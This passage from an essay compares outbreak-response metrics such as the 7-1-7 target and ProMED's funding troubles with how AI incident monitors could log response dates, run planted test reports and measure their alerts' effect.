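| Five countries, 2018–22 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Liberia, January 2024–June 2025 | 134 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Thailand, January 2024–June 2025 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

The difference between 27% and 50% shouldn't be read as progress, because the five countries picked events for which they had data, and 81 of Liberia's 134 events were mpox. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) concludes that countries that study their own responses get better at them. That is plausible, but the Alliance promotes the target, and these success rates don't show how fast the same countries would have been without it.

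The target is more convincing as a way to find the slow step. In the five countries, responders took a first action within a day of notification in 80% of events, but had all the actions in place within a week in only 49%. A review that recorded only the first action would have made the responses look much faster. In Thailand, about 3% of events happened in hotels, and none of those met the full target. Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge* describes a whooping cough outbreak in Vanuatu that took 26 days to detect, one day to report and 24 days to complete the early response, so faster reporting could have saved at most a day.

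In Thailand, the measuring led the authorities to change the rules for sharing data. A pilot team looked into why a diarrhoea outbreak in a camp had been detected late, and found that aid workers had been reporting to local health staff through the wrong channel.

The target doesn't account for outbreaks that nobody finds, since they have no dates and never lower the score. Officials could also make themselves look faster by choosing a later date of emergence. Thailand has senior epidemiologists check a random sample of at least a quarter of the records. *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, from Uganda, includes a form with a space next to each date for reviewers to explain how they determined it.

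### A log of dates for each AI incident

An AI monitor can keep the same kind of log, but it should also record when it first picked up a signal, because most of the delay may be outside its control. In this invented case, an insurer's software wrongly rejects claims for wheelchairs.

| Milestone | Date | How the editors know |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence: first wrongly rejected claim | 2 March | Insurer's logs, supplied in June |
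| Detection: first record by anyone | 9 March | Complaint to the insurer's call centre |
| Monitor's first signal | 14 April | Story in a local newspaper |
| Notification: someone able to act hears of it | 16 April | Insurance regulator's reply to the monitor |
| First response action | 17 April | Regulator's letter to the insurer |
| Early response complete | 12 May | Insurer's statement, confirmed by the regulator |

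This incident scored 7-38-26 against the target. The monitor took only two of the 38 days, so faster software would have saved almost no time. The other 36 days passed between the customer's complaint and the newspaper story, and an arrangement with a patients' group might have cut that delay by a month.

The seven response actions apply fairly well to AI incidents. Somebody has to start an investigation, estimate how many people the fault affects, confirm the cause from logs or by reproducing it, help those already harmed, switch off or repair the function, warn other users, and coordinate all this. The deadlines are less suitable, because a week is far too long to leave a chatbot recommending dangerous doses and may be too short to recalculate thousands of rejected claims. A monitor could log dates for a year and then set targets by type of harm.

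Incidents with missing dates should stay in the results as "unknown". They are probably slower than average, so dropping them would flatter everyone.

### Planted reports and changed decisions

Severe incidents are rare, so a monitor may go months without a real test of its procedures. Its staff can run their own tests with invented incidents. Someone who isn't on duty writes a realistic report, slips it into the monitor's intake, and records when the software flags it, when an analyst opens it and when an alert goes out. Sending the same invented accident in English on a Tuesday and in Portuguese on a Sunday would show how much the weekend and the language together slow the response.

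A planted report must not go on the open web, where other monitors and journalists could find it. The recipients must have agreed to exercises, and the organiser must reveal the test before anyone acts on it, for example by switching off a hospital's software. Analysts should know to treat a suspected exercise as a real report, or somebody will eventually dismiss a real death as a drill. Planted reports test only what happens after intake, so they can't reveal gaps in what reaches the system, such as a lack of journalists covering stopped benefits.

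The last thing to record is what the alerts changed. For every alert, the monitor can ask the recipient four things a few weeks later:

- What were you planning to do before you read it?
- What did you do?
- Had you already heard about the incident from someone else?
- Did acting on it turn out to be a mistake?

People tend to answer such questions generously when the service is free, so documents are better evidence than what they remember. A recall notice dated two days after the alert is good evidence, though not proof, that the alert mattered. User feedback like "We found it very helpful" adds little, because Gajewski and colleagues had already found plenty of it.

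For minor incidents, the monitor could run a stronger test. It could randomly choose half of its recipients to get an item in this Friday's digest, send it to the other half the following Friday, and see whether the first half acts sooner. Delaying a warning about a dangerous product this way would be indefensible, but the digest is by definition for items that can wait.

### Whether the monitor will still be running

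By 2014, some of the 11 systems that Gajewski and colleagues reviewed had shut down. ProMED later came close to shutting down too. In August 2023, 21 of its 38 paid editors and moderators went on strike, according to Science's *Long-running ProMED email service for alerting world to disease outbreaks* (2023), and it then published very few reports.

The cause was a funding shortfall at the International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID), which had covered ProMED's costs since 1999. ISID lost income in the pandemic when people stopped going to its conferences, according to a report republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. In ISID's *Statement on the Future of ProMED*, chief executive Linda MacKinnon wrote that more than a year of talks with ProMED's heaviest users had produced no funding, and that some moderators' payments might be two months late. iSchools' *Open Access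 and an Early Warning System* quotes ProMED as saying that many of its traditional funders had switched to grants for specific projects, on the assumption that governments and international bodies would pay the running costs.

ProMED survived by charging its readers. It relaunched with a new website in April 2025, and ISID's *31 Years Strong and Still Growing* says that many users were upset about paying. ISID's *2025 Impact Report* lists 14,962 users and 8,447 posts. The service had about 20,000 subscribers before the strike, though "users" and "subscribers" may not mean the same thing.

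Subscriptions can also deprive other monitors of signals. MacKinnon wrote that they would, in effect, stop "scrapers", the programs that copy ProMED's posts. Several automated systems had relied on copied signals in 2010.

New systems seem easier to fund than established ones. BEACON, which builds on HealthMap's experience and adds AI, launched with $6 million from the US National Science Foundation, the Gates Foundation and others, according to Boston University's *BEACON Launches Today, Delivering AI-powered Global Disease Surveillance*. It is unclear whether BEACON will still have funding in its tenth year.

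Funding is more awkward for AI monitors because the richest potential donors are the companies whose failures they record. Charging for access would avoid relying on them, but would shut out the local journalists and small charities who supply some of the best reports. Regulators and insurers who use the data could pay for it while the public reads it free, though ProMED asked its heaviest users for money and got nothing.

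Stability is easy enough to measure. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues devised a way to measure it on the WHO's platform by logging unscheduled outages and days with technical problems, but dropped the measure because the officers ranked other qualities higher. An AI incident monitor could publish a similar log and report how many months its current funds will last. It could also arrange for a library or university to hold a copy of its records.

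An incident database should also report what share of its new entries comes from its busiest contributor. The AI Incident Database depends heavily on Atherton, so a useful test would be for a colleague to plant a few reports while he is away for two weeks.
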